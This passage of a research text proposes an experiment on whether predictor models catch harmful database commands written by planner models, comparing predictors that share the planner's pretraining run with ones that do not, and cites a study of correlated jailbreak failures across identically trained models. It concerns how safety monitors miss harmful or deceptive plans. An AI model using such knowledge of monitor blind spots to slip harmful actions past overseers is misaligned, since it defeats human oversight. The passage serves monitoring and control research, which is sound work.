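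A designer could adapt the method in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took one-billion-parameter base models that others had pretrained three times on each of 25 text collections, and made two models from each by running the same safety training twice. They then compared which harmful requests the models failed to refuse. The failure rates on individual requests correlated at 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from different runs on the same text, and 0.779 for models from runs on different text. Repeating the pretraining run therefore lowered the correlation far more than changing the text did. However, fine-tuning teaches models to refuse, while false beliefs about databases may depend more on what the pretraining text contains.

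For plans, the experiment would go like this. From each of several pretraining runs, researchers fine-tune one planner and one predictor on separate examples, and keep only predictors that are about equally accurate on a common set of forecasts. The planners write commands for databases that a program can generate and reset, and every command runs. Every predictor then forecasts the harmful commands of every planner, along with their safe twins, at the same false-alarm rate. A regression separates the causes of a miss:

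$$\log\frac{P(\text{miss})}{1-P(\text{miss})} = \alpha_v + \beta_g + \delta\,\mathbf{1}[\text{same text}] + \sigma\,\mathbf{1}[\text{same run}] + u_i.$$

Here $\alpha_v$ is the leniency of predictor $v$, $\beta_g$ is how deceptive the harmful plans from planner $g$ are to predictors in general, and $u_i$ is the difficulty of plan $i$. The penalty for sharing text is $\delta$, and the additional penalty for sharing weights is $\sigma$. Researchers would fit the equation separately for misconceptions and slips, and $\sigma$ should be large for misconceptions and close to zero, or negative, for slips. They could estimate each plan's difficulty with a method from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which has each model answer every question five times, then uses all the models outside a pair to estimate how often that pair would agree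 on a wrong answer.

The number of pretraining runs limits the experiment more than the number of plans, because $\sigma$ is estimated by comparing runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten runs at each of five sizes, which gives ten same-run pairs and 90 ordered pairs from different runs at each size. Its largest model has 410 million parameters, probably too few to plan anything in a database. The base models that Chang and colleagues used are somewhat larger and could perhaps learn to write single delete commands and predict their effects. A developer with two frontier models of similar ability from separate pretraining runs could do a small version of the experiment with two planners and two predictors. That version couldn't separate $\sigma$ from the peculiarities of the two runs, but it would show how often a predictor from the other run catches mistakes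 that a predictor built on the planner's own base model misses.
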